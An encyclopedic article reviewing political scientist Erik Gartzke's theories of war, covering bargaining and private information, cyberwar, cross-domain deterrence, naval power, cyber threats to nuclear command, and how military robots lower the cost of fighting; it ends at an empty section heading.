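# Erik Gartzke on cross-domain deterrence and AI in military conflict

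## Why wars happen, and when a new weapon matters

Erik Gartzke is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies why states fight and how new weapons change their reasons for fighting. Much of his work concerns coercion, the use of threats or harm to make another side choose what one wants, and deterrence, which is coercion meant to prevent an act. With Jon Lindsay of the Georgia Institute of Technology, he has written at length on cross-domain deterrence, the use of one kind of capability, such as warships, to deter threats of another kind, such as cyberattacks. That work is now relevant to drones, military automation and artificial intelligence (AI), and all of it is based on one account of why wars happen.

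Gartzke received his PhD from the University of Iowa in 1997, taught at Pennsylvania State University and then Columbia, and has worked at the University of California San Diego since 2007. In 2016 he launched the university's Center for Peace and Security Studies (cPASS), which received $3.32 million from the Charles Koch Foundation in 2017, according to the university's news office (Piercey and Kiderra 2017). He is also a non-resident fellow at Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors restraint in US foreign policy. Its profile of him, *Erik Gartzke*, which lists his articles up to October 2026, gives his title at the center as "founding director", while the undated profile on the cPASS website gives it as director. In 2026 he wrote opinion pieces predicting that the United States would fail in its war with Iran.

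### Bargaining in place of fighting

Fighting kills people and destroys property, and nearly every war ends in some settlement. Why don't the two sides agree on that settlement beforehand and keep what the war would have destroyed? The historian Geoffrey Blainey's classic answer, in *The Causes of War* (1973), is that they disagree about who would win. The political scientist James Fearon gave the puzzle its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that the usual explanations, such as the absence of a world government or the hope of gain, show why a leader might find war attractive but not why two leaders fail to find a deal that both would like better.

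A side's capability is what it can do by force. Its resolve is how much loss it will accept for what is in dispute. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

An invented example shows how the range can vanish. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. A believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 70 from a war, less 15, and will accept no less than 55 in a settlement. B believes A's chance is only 50%, so it expects to keep 50 by fighting, less 15, and would give up as much as 65 to avoid a war. Any settlement that gives A between 55 and 65 suits them both, despite their disagreement. If A instead puts its chance at 80% and B puts it at 40%, A will accept no less than 65 and B will give up no more than 55, so they may fight. A deal exists as long as the gap between the two estimates,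 multiplied by the 100 at stake, is no bigger than the combined cost of war, which is 30.

Fearon argues that A and B may fail to close that gap by sharing what they know, because each has private information about its own capability or resolve and a reason to lie about it. A weak state that passes for a strong one gets better terms. Since everyone knows this, states give little weight to what others merely say. A costly signal is more credible because a less resolved state would not send it. Lindsay (2024) describes the two standard kinds in *The More Dismal Science*. A state can tie its hands, for example by stationing troops where an attack would draw it in, or it can sink costs by mobilizing its army. Fighting is the costliest signal. Gartzke (2019) writes in *Blood and robots* that combatants learn as they fight and can stop once they agree on how the rest of the war would go.

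Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when both sides are fully informed. It arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have an incentive to break it. A rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court can enforce the promise, so its declining neighbor may prefer to fight now. Fearon also considered stakes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but gave them less weight because a side payment can usually make up the difference.

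On this theory, a new weapon can make one side stronger without making war more likely. Suppose A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 50%, so the bargaining range runs from 35 to 65. If A then unveils a missile that both accept has raised its chance to 70%, the range moves to 55 to 85. B is worse off by about 20 and has every reason to resent it, but the range is as wide as before and neither side has gained a reason to fight. A weapon does make war more likely when rivals cannot judge what it does, when it reduces the losses they expect from fighting, or when it shifts power so fast that they can no longer believe each other's promises.

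### What nobody can observe

In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) took Fearon's argument further than Fearon had, claiming that the outbreak of war belongs in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical model's variables leave unexplained.

Gartzke starts from the reservation price, the least a state will accept instead of fighting. An opponent takes whatever it can observe about that price into account when making an offer, so nothing observable can explain why the offer fails. War therefore requires uncertainty about the price and a motive for hiding it. But uncertainty can't be sufficient, because plenty of uncertain states stay at peace. Some overestimate their opponent's price and get a deal by offering more than they needed to, while those that underestimate it offer too little and end up at war.

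Gartzke argues that nothing systematic separates the states that guess high from those that guess low. If some regular feature of states led them to guess low, rational leaders would notice and correct for it. He compares these leaders to an archer who allows for everything that regularly affects an arrow's flight but still cannot land two arrows in exactly the same spot. The errors that remain are specific to each occasion, and researchers who know no more than the participants did cannot predict them either. Gartzke likens explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

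They can still explain a good deal about peace. States with no quarrel, or no means of reaching each other, seldom fight, and pairs of states that signal well should fight less than pairs that signal badly. Case studies face the most difficulty, because a historian who finds the same conditions before several wars must also account for other crises, perhaps just as many, in which those conditions were present and no war followed.

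The argument depends heavily on the premise that leaders' beliefs are right on average. If leaders are habitually overconfident, overconfidence is a cause of war that an outsider could detect in advance, and Gartzke accepts that explaining it would take a different theory.

The proof in the 1999 article also contained a plain mistake. In it, two states divide $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs A $20. B's cost is private and could be anywhere from zero to C. Gartzke reasoned that A would demand the most that an opponent with average costs would accept, so half of such crises would end in war. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) redid the calculation in *Testing War in the Error Term*. Because A also loses $20 if B refuses, it demands $10 less than in the original proof, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/C. If C is $50, A demands $65 and runs a 30% risk of war.

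The number depends on costs that researchers can hardly measure, so they cannot say what frequency of war would confirm the theory. That took away much of the advantage Gartzke had claimed for large statistical samples. It also narrows the original thesis in a way that matters for everything he wrote later. Chance still determines which crisis turns violent, but the odds depend on A's own cost of fighting, which A knows. A state with lower costs of fighting demands more and accepts a greater risk of war.

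Commitment problems are the more serious objection, since they can cause war between states that know everything about each other. Gartzke anticipated this and asked how such a war could end. Suppose state A attacks state B because it doesn't trust B to show restraint once B grows stronger. If the attack cripples B, then A can't credibly promise restraint either. The two may eventually find terms that hold, but well-informed states could have found those terms before fighting. Otherwise they fight until one side is physically unable to continue, a prospect that would deter most states from starting. Gartzke concluded that wars caused by commitment problems must be intense and relatively rare.

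Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives reasons to doubt that this is a complete explanation. In the standard models, a fully informed state always buys off a dissatisfied rival, however much it has to concede, because peace saves what the war would have destroyed. Britain in 1939 did not behave that way. Through the 1930s its leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions. The more they learned, the readier they were to fight. Days before the war the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east: "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Long civil wars are hard to explain for a similar reason. After a few years the fighters know each other's strength very well, yet 39 of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Powell argues that the common cause is large, rapid shifts of power,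 because a side that becomes stronger may not keep the promises it made when it was weaker. Separately, he argues that a state may attack because arming forever to deter a threat would cost more than trying to eliminate it.

Gartzke's claim that long wars are "relatively rare" holds up fairly well for wars between states but looks wrong for civil wars. The 78 interstate wars that Powell cites for 1816 to 1985 averaged about fifteen months, and only 13 lasted three years or more, though the long ones were among the most destructive. Gartzke also asks why such wars ever stop. One answer is that fighting can destroy the growth that made the promise unbelievable, which no treaty signed beforehand could do. Gartzke allowed for this in 2019 but called the circumstances narrow.

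Powell still thinks uncertainty was critical in the 1930s and that it may explain the early phase of many civil wars. Private information is one cause of war, but Gartzke was too quick to treat it as nearly the only one. The point about visible weapons holds when power changes slowly. States can bargain around a change that both can see, provided it is slow enough for their promises to last.

### Cyberwar as a test case

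In 2012 the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", and many analysts expected hackers to overturn the advantages of rich, networked countries. Gartzke replied in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) by asking what an attacker would gain from a cyberattack. The ability to do harm predicts very little about whether someone will do it. Any driver waiting at a crossing could kill the pedestrians in front of the car, and the United States could probably conquer Canada. People and states mostly refrain because the harm would gain them nothing.

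Force can gain something by conquest or by coercion. Gartzke later illustrated the difference with a mugging. A mugger who demands a wallet is using coercion, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. If he knocks the victim unconscious and takes the wallet, he is using conquest. Gartzke's case against cyberwar is that network attacks alone are bad at both.

Cyberattacks are bad at conquest because most of the damage is temporary. Once engineers restore the power and reopen the airport, the balance of strength is what it was before. Gartzke illustrates this with a hypothetical version of Pearl Harbor. Japan launched the real raid to weaken the US fleet long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its gains. If its bombs could only have disabled ships for hours or weeks, Japan would have brought a total war on itself and gained almost no time, and its planners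 would almost certainly have preferred not to start the war. A temporary blackout is worth causing only if something permanent, such as an invasion, follows quickly.

Cyber coercion fails because a state that threatens to shut down an enemy's phone network has to prove that it can, and doing so shows the enemy the vulnerability it needs to patch. Gartzke calls these "use and lose" capabilities. By contrast, the United States could threaten openly with stealth aircraft because countermeasures were slow to arrive, so it lost hardly any military advantage by revealing them. Many analysts worried that anonymity would leave victims not knowing whom to punish, but it also hampers the attacker, because victims can't make concessions to an enemy they can't identify.

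He therefore predicted, against the prevailing view, that cyberattacks would appeal most to strong states facing weak ones, since the strong have the forces to exploit a brief advantage. He thought an invading country would almost certainly attack its target's networks at the same time, but would be very unlikely to send hackers in place of soldiers. His clearest example was Georgia in 2008, where Russia combined cyberattacks with an invasion and the tanks mattered more. He made an exception for espionage, which he thought the internet might change a great deal, perhaps for the better, since states with fewer secrets are less able to surprise each other and can reach a bargain more easily.

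Gartzke's own theory supports a less reassuring reading than the article's tone suggests. A capability that a state must hide in order to keep is the kind of private information that stops rivals from agreeing on terms. Lindsay likewise says that secret weapons in general make miscalculation more likely if they add power without reducing uncertainty. A cyber weapon may be a poor tool of coercion and still help to cause a war, especially if its hidden target is a nuclear command system. Gartzke and Lindsay took up that danger later.

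The same issue of *International Security* carried the opposite case. Lucas Kello's *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) argued that scholars were neglecting a real transformation, though he did not claim that code had changed the nature of war. In the introduction, reproduced in a blog post of the same title (Goldsmith 2013), he wrote that cyberweapons expand the range of possible harm "between the concepts of war and peace". The weapons are potent, defense against them is difficult, and groups other than states can use them to do economic and social damage.

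A year later, Lindsay and Kello debated the matter in *A Cyber Disagreement*, in the journal's correspondence pages. Lindsay, who was already working with Gartzke, asked where all the major attacks were. He knew of only one that had damaged physical infrastructure: Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment. It was expensive, not a cheap weapon for the weak. The US government had reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, on top of what its intelligence agencies had already spent on skills and equipment. Stuxnet's designers also limited the damage, because the attack depended on staying hidden. Lindsay added that blockades and sanctions had long inflicted harm short of war.

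Kello answered with a list of increasingly harmful cyberattacks. They disrupted government and banking in Estonia in 2007, paralyzed Georgia's central bank and communications in 2008, wrecked hundreds of centrifuges in Iran, and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the world's largest oil firm. He argued that the lack of anything worse might show only that attackers fear retaliation, and pointed to the absence of nuclear attacks as a parallel.

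That comparison does not help Kello much. Nuclear weapons deter because rivals can see the arsenals and know what they do, while a cyber weapon usually has to stay hidden. If attackers hold back because they fear retaliation, then conventional military power still limits what they do, as Gartzke had said. Kello's better argument was about accidental crises. He granted that code had killed nobody and coerces poorly, but he worried that a state might mistake spying for the first move of an attack, or that private hackers might drag governments into a crisis they did not want. He noted that Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause in 2007. He developed this concern with non-state actors in a later book, *The Virtual Weapon and International Order*. Gartzke's article does little to answer the argument about accidents, because its reasoning about what attackers stand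 to gain does not cover crises that nobody planned.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the kind of war the predictions were about. As the invasion began on February 24, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used, run by the American company Viasat. Western governments blamed Russia. As Gartzke expected, Russia had used hackers and ground forces together, and when the ground assault on Kyiv failed, Russia could not turn the disruption into a lasting gain. In December 2023, another cyberattack shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with some 24 million customers. The company restored service within about a week, and Ukraine conceded nothing. The Viasat attack also gave some support to Kello's concerns, because it cut remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, a NATO member that was not at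 war, although no military crisis followed.

These episodes support Gartzke's view of conquest and coercion, but they come from a single war and a defender with unusual experience. Russian hackers had already cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015, and foreign technology companies helped protect its networks after the invasion. A country with less experience and less outside help might have fared much worse.

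## Cross-domain deterrence: threats of different kinds

Gartzke argued that cyberattacks achieve most when combined with other forces. If so, a government that wants to deter them can threaten the state behind the hackers with sanctions or an airstrike, rather than with a cyberattack of its own. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) gives such threats as an example of cross-domain deterrence.

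Classical deterrence theory grew out of the problem of using nuclear weapons to prevent a nuclear war. The threat and the attack were of the same kind, so theorists had little reason to ask which weapon a state should threaten with. Lindsay and Gartzke treat this as a special case of a much older practice. Athens tried to deter Sparta with its navy, while Sparta relied on its army. Britain's navy long discouraged invasion by stronger continental armies. In 1940 Germany tried to get around that navy by defeating the Royal Air Force first, and after losing the Battle of Britain it turned to submarines. Lindsay and Gartzke take such workarounds as a sign that deterrence works, since a rival looks for another way to attack only when the direct one is blocked.

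"Integrated deterrence" is a later phrase with a different meaning. The Biden administration centered its 2022 National Defense Strategy on it, as a policy of coordinating every domain, government agency and ally into one overall deterrent. Cross-domain deterrence means only using one kind of threat against another, and does not imply that all the different kinds will work well together.

### From the Pentagon to San Diego

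The term "cross-domain deterrence" came from American officials and seems to have started inside US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. In their 2019 essay collection, *Cross-Domain Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay date it to the end of the George W. Bush administration, when policymakers feared attacks on military systems in space and cyberspace. US forces rely on satellites for communications, navigation and warning of missile launches. In 2007 China tested an antisatellite weapon that left a large cloud of debris in orbit.

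In 2010 the Pentagon set up a working group on cross-domain deterrence and gave outside scholars classified briefings. Lindsay and Gartzke report that its greatest concern was how little anyone knew about how rivals would interpret moves involving the new weapons. States had no history of using them and no shared sense of what counted as a proportionate response. One side might mistake the other's attempt to calm tensions for the start of an attack.

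The research project at UC San Diego followed, with money from the Minerva Initiative, the Pentagon's social science funding program. The university describes the problem as an old one that new technology has made harder, especially where weapons and civilian infrastructure depend on each other.

In the 2019 volume, Gartzke and Lindsay claim that how a state chooses to deter affects the quality of the deterrence it gets. They would be wrong if an armored division and an aircraft carrier of equal cost had the same effect on a rival's decisions, and political scientists could then go on adding up military power as a single quantity. Without a claim that can be tested in this way, "cross-domain" could add very little to "deterrence", because the concept covers Sparta, the Battle of Britain and economic sanctions, and almost every state that deters anyone has more than one kind of force.

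The chapters in Lindsay and Gartzke's edited volume cover subjects from antisatellite weapons to the use of refugees as a threat. Joshua Rovner's chapter is about Athens and Sparta. Each relied on its own strength to discourage war, but shifting alliances made it hard to tell who was stronger, and war broke out anyway. The same strengths then prolonged the war, because neither side dared to attempt a decisive attack in the other's favored domain. Rupal Mehta's chapter is about nuclear powers that promise to defend their allies. Submarines protect a country's own missiles very well from a first strike, but an ally may doubt that the country would use those missiles to defend it as readily as it would use forces already in danger.

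### Forces that stay and forces that can leave

Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare how well six kinds of capability serve three aims: making threats believable, fighting effectively, and keeping costs and risks low. They count nuclear weapons as a separate domain because their political effects are so unlike those of other weapons. The ratings are Lindsay and Gartzke's judgments, based on existing scholarship, and allow for many exceptions.

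| Aim | Land | Sea | Air | Nuclear | Space | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threats | Strong | Depends | Weak | Strong | Depends | Weak |
| Fighting power | Depends | Strong | Strong | Depends | Strong | Depends |
| Low cost and risk | Weak | Depends | Depends | Weak | Strong | Strong |

Roughly speaking, the newer domains are better for fighting or spying and worse for making promises. Nuclear weapons are an exception. They travel through air and space, but politically they are more like an army, because nobody can doubt what they would do.

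An army makes a threat believable because it is slow, bulky and expensive. A rival can see that it has arrived and that it can't leave in a hurry. During the Cold War, Europeans asked whether the United States would sacrifice Washington to save Paris or Bonn. American troops in West Germany were part of the answer. They might not have stopped a Soviet invasion, but many of them would have died in it, and the United States would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war. NATO also kept its forces close to the border to show West Germans and the Soviet Union that it meant to defend all of West Germany, although spreading them in depth across Western Europe would probably have made them better at fighting.

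A small force of this kind may not stop an attacker from seizing what it wants in a few days. The protector would then have to decide whether to start a larger war to get it back, and the deaths of a few hundred soldiers may not be enough to make it do so. Lindsay and Gartzke accept that a force able to defend its ground deters better than one too weak to hold it.

The war in Ukraine is consistent with their account but is weak evidence for it. In December 2021 President Biden threatened Russia with severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine and said he did not plan to send American troops to fight there. This cross-domain threat failed to prevent the invasion. Russia did not invade the Baltic states, where NATO had stationed multinational battlegroups since 2017. But the Baltic states also belonged to NATO and Ukraine did not, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the troops from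 the effect of the treaty.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2020), in *The Influence of Seapower on Politics*, repeat a story about Berber riflemen who would dismount and tie one ankle to the thigh in front of an enemy. They plainly could not run away, so the enemy hesitated while the rest of the tribe escaped. A warship has the opposite problem, because it can always leave. If a battleship's guns were set in concrete on the shore, everyone would know that they would fire on any ship within range and that they would still be there tomorrow. On the battleship, the same guns can threaten many coasts, but only one at a time, and the captain may decide that a particular coast isn't worth the risk.

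Gartzke and Lindsay compare a navy to a bank that has promised its cash to more customers than it could pay at once. Making more commitments than it can meet at once gives a naval power influence in many places, but it also leads to two kinds of mistake. Rivals may wrongly conclude that the fleet won't come or won't stay. The naval power may be tempted into distant quarrels that matter far more to the people who live there, and then find that they will endure more punishment than it expected.

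### Counting ships and disputes

To test this, Gartzke and Lindsay checked whether one state in a pair had started a militarized dispute, which could be anything from a threat or show of force to war, with the other in a given year. They compared the results with each state's naval tonnage, mostly measured as a share of the world total, using records of navies from 1865 to 2011. They also controlled for military spending, the distance between the two states, and other factors, so that a large navy would not simply stand in for a rich or powerful country.

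States with disproportionately large navies fought farther from home. Other governments were more likely to send them diplomats, which Gartzke and Lindsay use as a rough measure of influence. These states also got into more disputes, and the risk rose steeply for those with the largest navies. Many advocates of sea power would have expected the first two results but not the third, since they generally believe that strong navies keep the peace.

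Battleships and submarines were associated with more disputes than their tonnage alone would predict, and aircraft carriers with slightly fewer. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a carrier can show from a safe distance that its government cares, while a submarine has to hide to be useful and so can't. The increase in disputes was clearest for diesel attack submarines. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are different, because rivals only need to know that they exist.

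The evidence on distance is firmer than the evidence on carriers and influence. In an appendix, Gartzke and Lindsay added controls for pairs that included the United States, for different historical periods and for nuclear status, and the results on distance stayed much the same. In the first model, carriers appeared to reduce diplomatic recognition, and the result turned positive only when Gartzke and Lindsay let the effect change with the number of carriers.

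The link between navies and disputes has more than one possible explanation. A government may build ships because it already expects trouble overseas. Gartzke and Lindsay reply that this wouldn't explain why other states are also more willing to fight a naval power. But a state that can reach more countries also has more countries to quarrel with, even when everyone's intentions are clear. The data also count shows of force as disputes, so a navy that often sails toward other countries' coasts adds to the total through its routine work. The study doesn't measure uncertainty itself. The correlation is good evidence that large navies don't bring calm, but much weaker evidence that uncertainty about naval powers' intentions causes the disputes.

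The study bears directly on offshore balancing, a policy some scholars favor in which the United States would bring troops home and rely on ships and aircraft to intervene when a region's balance of power is in danger. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that this could lead to more frequent disputes, because rivals would find American intentions harder to read. Their warning is a problem for advocates of restraint, including Defense Priorities, where Gartzke is now a fellow.

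### Why there is no best mix

Gartzke and Lindsay describe the trade-off as one between "winning" and "warning". Winning means getting one's way, by force if necessary. Warning means making one's interests and capabilities so clear that the other side prefers a deal. NATO's troops on the German border were better placed for warning than for winning, while a submarine is better suited to winning.

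Gartzke and Lindsay (2024), in *Elements of Deterrence*, combine a decade of this work into a general theory and add other aims, such as saving money and avoiding war. These can conflict too. A government that cares only about avoiding war can give its rival whatever the rival demands, but then it fails to protect what it set out to defend. If it arms heavily instead, it may fail to prevent a war, even if it wins.

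Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, explains in a note on the book that it treats deterrence as a set of policies: coercion, defense, accommodation and deception. Different technologies suit different policies. Nuclear weapons are good for coercion and cyber operations for deception. Space systems help with accommodation because they make military activity more transparent. Displaying a weapon may strengthen a threat but spoil a surprise, so if a state tries to pursue every policy, some of its efforts will undermine others.

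Janice Gross Stein of the University of Toronto, in an endorsement on the publisher's page for *Elements of Deterrence*, reads the book as finding integrated deterrence impossible. Kroenig takes it to show only that the search for one strategy that is best overall will fail, so policymakers must first decide what they want most. This narrower reading fits the history better. Late in the Cold War, NATO planned to use air power against Soviet forces in Eastern Europe before they could reach the front. This improved its chances of stopping an invasion while its troops stayed near the border, where they were politically most useful. New technology and doctrine had eased the old trade-off between these aims. Combining domains can work, provided that a government knows which weakness it is trying to cover.

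The theory offers little help with the decision itself. Lindsay and Gartzke say that a state's priorities come from its leaders, domestic politics or culture, which lie outside the bargaining model. This is reasonable, but it makes the general theory hard to test. If a deterrent fails, a defender of the theory can always say that the government put some other aim first. Narrower predictions, such as the one about navies, are easier to prove wrong and deserve more weight.

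### A deterrent that has secretly failed

The sharpest conflict between winning and warning comes from combining cyber operations with nuclear weapons. This point builds on Gartzke and Lindsay's *Weaving Tangled Webs* (2015), where they disputed the common belief that cyberspace favors the attacker. They argued that it favors deception, which defenders can use too. Defenders can set up decoy systems to waste an intruder's time, plant false files, or watch quietly to learn who has broken in. An attacker inside a complicated network also has to be careful, because one mistake may expose the whole operation.

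Nuclear deterrence works in the opposite way. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear weapons have kept the peace partly because states can show them off. Most weapons lose some of their value once an enemy has studied them, but a nuclear missile loses little because the enemy can't reliably stop it. The Soviet Union, secretive about almost everything else, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Each superpower could see roughly how much damage a war would do, so the two had much less to disagree about.

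Now suppose state A secretly gains the ability to disrupt state B's nuclear command. Both sides had been almost certain that B could retaliate against any attack. A now thinks the chance is only 10%, while B is as confident as before. If a crisis begins, A sees no reason to back down, and B takes risks it would never take if it knew the truth. A could correct B's mistake by revealing what it has done, but B would then repair its systems and A would lose the advantage. B might promise not to fix the flaw if A revealed it, but A would have no reason to believe this promise. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It is an extreme case of the private information that causes wars in Gartzke's earlier theory.

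Other analysts had worried more about what happens when B finds out. Stephen Cimbala, for example, feared that a government that suddenly discovered holes in its warning systems might launch its weapons before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this could happen, but point out that the discovery might also persuade B to compromise by showing it that it was weaker than it had thought. If B finds and repairs the damage, the two sides again have similar estimates of each other's strength, though B now has good reason to think A is hostile. Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about an operation that works perfectly, because nothing then corrects B's confidence.

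Gartzke and Lindsay argue that nuclear states whose command systems have been compromised will tend to underestimate the danger, even if nuclear states know about hacking and allow for it. This is consistent with Gartzke's older assumption that leaders are right on average. Suppose that one of ten nuclear states has a compromised command system, and that each state correctly puts its own risk at one in ten. The nine unaffected states are slightly too worried, while the compromised state is far too confident because it has no way of knowing that it is the one affected.

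The danger is greatest between a strong state and a weak one. Gartzke and Lindsay's main example is the United States and North Korea. The strong state has the skill to get into the weak state's systems, and the weak state is less likely to notice. The strong state also has more to gain, because a small arsenal is easier to disable. It may want this capability only to limit the damage if deterrence fails, but having it makes failure more likely because it gives the two sides different beliefs about who would prevail.

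The argument depends on how far A trusts its own secret weapon. A can't test it properly without risking discovery, and B may change its systems at any time. As Gartzke and Lindsay observe, a single missile that gets through could kill millions, so even a 10% chance of retaliation should make a government hesitate. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, also stresses how difficult such operations are. An attacker with realistic doubts would behave more cautiously than A does in the example, and the gap between the two sides' beliefs would be smaller. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the overall risk as tiny and the increase as slight, and consider it important only because nuclear war would be so destructive.

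States can sometimes reveal a secret capability without ruining it. Brendan Green and Austin Long studied Soviet perceptions of such signals for the 2019 volume. Late in the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American forces could threaten its missile submarines and mobile missiles, but withheld the details that would have helped Moscow respond. Both sides then had a more accurate idea of the balance. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that states can often do this with cyber operations against nuclear command, because disclosing such operations usually ruins them.

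## Robots and the cost of war

A robot that fights in a soldier's place can lead to war because its owner can fight while losing fewer soldiers. This can happen even if nobody's estimate of the odds changes, whereas a secret cyber weapon can lead to war by leaving two rivals with different ideas of who would win. Gartzke developed the argument about robots in *Blood and robots*, published in 2019. He had presented an early version at a British defense symposium in 2014, when armed drones were mostly American aircraft hunting militants.

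The article deals with remotely piloted vehicles and with military automation more generally. Its argument depends little on how intelligent the machines are. Gartzke writes that they don't need to fight better than soldiers, because their main advantage is that they keep their owner's people out of danger.

### Why war has to hurt

Gartzke argues that war settles disputes through the losses it inflicts. The prospect of losses gives both sides a reason to look for a deal, and a side that keeps fighting despite its losses shows how much it cares about the dispute. Armies have long replaced soldiers with tanks, artillery and aircraft where they could, but someone still had to be near the fighting to make decisions. Once that person can make them from another country, a state can inflict harm with little risk of being harmed itself.

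Gartzke illustrates the problem with a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight their war as a computer simulation, and the citizens whom the computer counts as casualties report to disintegration booths. Such a war would show how much each planet was willing to suffer, but not which one had the stronger forces. A battle between robots instead shows whose machines are better, but because neither owner has risked what it values most, neither learns how much the other would endure.

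Gartzke concludes that states will use force more often, but that their wars will resolve less. He expects automation to do more to revive armies than navies or air forces. He also concludes that states and armed groups will be less reluctant to attack civilians, because an enemy with no soldiers on the battlefield still has people elsewhere to attack.

The earlier example of A and B shows why force becomes more tempting. They dispute something worth 100, and A puts its chance of winning at 70% while B puts A's chance at 50%. When a war would cost each of them 15, they can settle on anything that gives A between 55 and 65. If robots cut A's cost to 2, A expects 68 from a war and will accept no less, while B will still concede at most 65. They can no longer settle, even though neither has changed its estimate of A's chances.

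Lower costs of fighting would not have caused this war if the two sides had agreed on the odds. If both put A's chance of winning at 50%, A would accept 48 and B would give up as much as 65, so they could settle. But to be sure of avoiding war, they also need to know each other's costs. In the model that Coletta and Gartzke corrected in 2003, both sides know that the odds are even, but only B knows what a war would cost B. If that cost could be anything up to $50, A demands $74 instead of $65 when its own cost falls from $20 to $2, and the risk of war rises from 30% to 48%.

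The American drone campaigns give some support to the prediction about frequency. In *Is Technology the Answer?*, Walsh (2018) describes how the United States increased its drone strikes in Pakistan from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010 and extended them to Yemen, Libya, Iraq and Syria. It first targeted the leaders of groups that attacked the United States, and later also struck lower-ranking militants, many of whom were mainly fighting their local government. In earlier survey research, Walsh had found that Americans were more willing to support a drone strike than an otherwise identical attack that put American personnel at risk.

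Gartzke's prediction about armies is less well supported. Bombers and submarines cannot control a town, and the soldiers who can are expensive, so ground forces have much to gain from machines that could patrol. Yet he also argues that automation makes territory less useful as a source of military strength, since a country's power will come from its factories rather than its farms and population. Armies would then get better at taking land while governments had less reason to want it, except perhaps for its resources.

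### Robots against people

Gartzke first imagines a rich state that sends machines against an opponent who still fights with people, as the United States did in Pakistan and Yemen. The opponent gains little by shooting down drones. But it may doubt the rich state's resolve, since a government that risks only machines may have joined the war because its own people were not in danger. Gartzke therefore expects the weaker side to avoid decisive battles and drag out the war. He expects it to hide in cities and attack the rich state's leaders, supplies and allies, and eventually its population, hoping that a fairly small loss of life will persuade the rich state to leave.

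Gartzke's example is Mogadishu in 1993, where the forces of the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid killed 18 American soldiers fighting in the city and President Clinton decided to withdraw. The case supports the idea that a state with little at stake may give up after small losses, but Aidid had soldiers to attack and did not have to look for civilians.

The weaker side can also give in. Gartzke accepts that some groups will have to concede because they are unwilling to attack civilians, and that others will settle because everyone can see how a war would end. He also writes that automation should mainly move conflicts to new places, bringing peace to some areas while states start using force in others they once thought marginal. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that conflict will become more frequent. Both can be true only if the new conflicts outnumber the ones that weaker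 sides now avoid, and he gives no clear reason to expect that.

### Robots against robots

In Gartzke's other scenario, both sides field machines, and one side's machines destroy the other's. The loser has suffered no deaths and can still refuse the winner's terms. Gartzke compares this with the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks. The bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not make him withdraw from Kuwait. The example is less clear than Gartzke suggests, because the bombing may have achieved part of what the coalition wanted. Shortly before the ground offensive, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal, but the coalition rejected the plan because of its conditions.

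Gartzke expects one side to start killing people to break such a deadlock, and he points to the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping to limit casualties by using heavy bombers to destroy military targets, which would spare them the trench warfare of the previous war. Bomber crews could seldom hit those targets, so they bombed whole cities and killed enormous numbers of civilians.

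This is a useful warning, but the Allies turned to bombing cities largely because their bombs were inaccurate, not because they had run out of soldiers to fight, and drones are much more precise. Walsh cites Avery Plaw and Matthew Fricker's estimate that American drones in Pakistan killed between 19 and 26 militants for every confirmed civilian, excluding victims they could not classify. Gartzke would answer that even a precise weapon can't force a deal on an enemy who doesn't mind losing machines.

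The step from a lost robot battle to dead civilians is the weakest in Gartzke's argument, and he describes several alternatives. The loser may concede if the dispute is not very important to it, or it may build better robots or find allies. The winner may bomb the factories that make the robots. Gartzke replies that a country without robots or factories can still refuse to concede, so in a serious dispute, the winner of the battle will eventually have to threaten people.

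That is true of coercion but not always of conquest. A winner whose machines can take and hold the land it wants does not need the loser's consent. Gartzke accepts that wars of conquest with limited aims can be short, though he adds that the losers often rearm and try again.

Killing civilians also has to be an effective way to coerce an opponent. The political scientist Robert Pape, whose research Walsh summarizes, found that air attacks on military targets coerce governments more effectively than bombing civilians does. Guerrillas are harder to coerce with either kind of bombing because they need few supplies.

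Gartzke also considers whether robots might become too valuable to risk. Britain and Germany kept their great fleets in port for most of the First World War for this reason, while soldiers died in the trenches. States that valued their robot armies as highly might send people to fight instead, or might avoid war altogether.

Attacks on civilians are therefore most likely from a side that cares too much to concede, has little chance of defeating its enemy's forces, and can reach its enemy's civilians. This describes some insurgents and terrorists well, but few states.

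### Drone strikes in Pakistan

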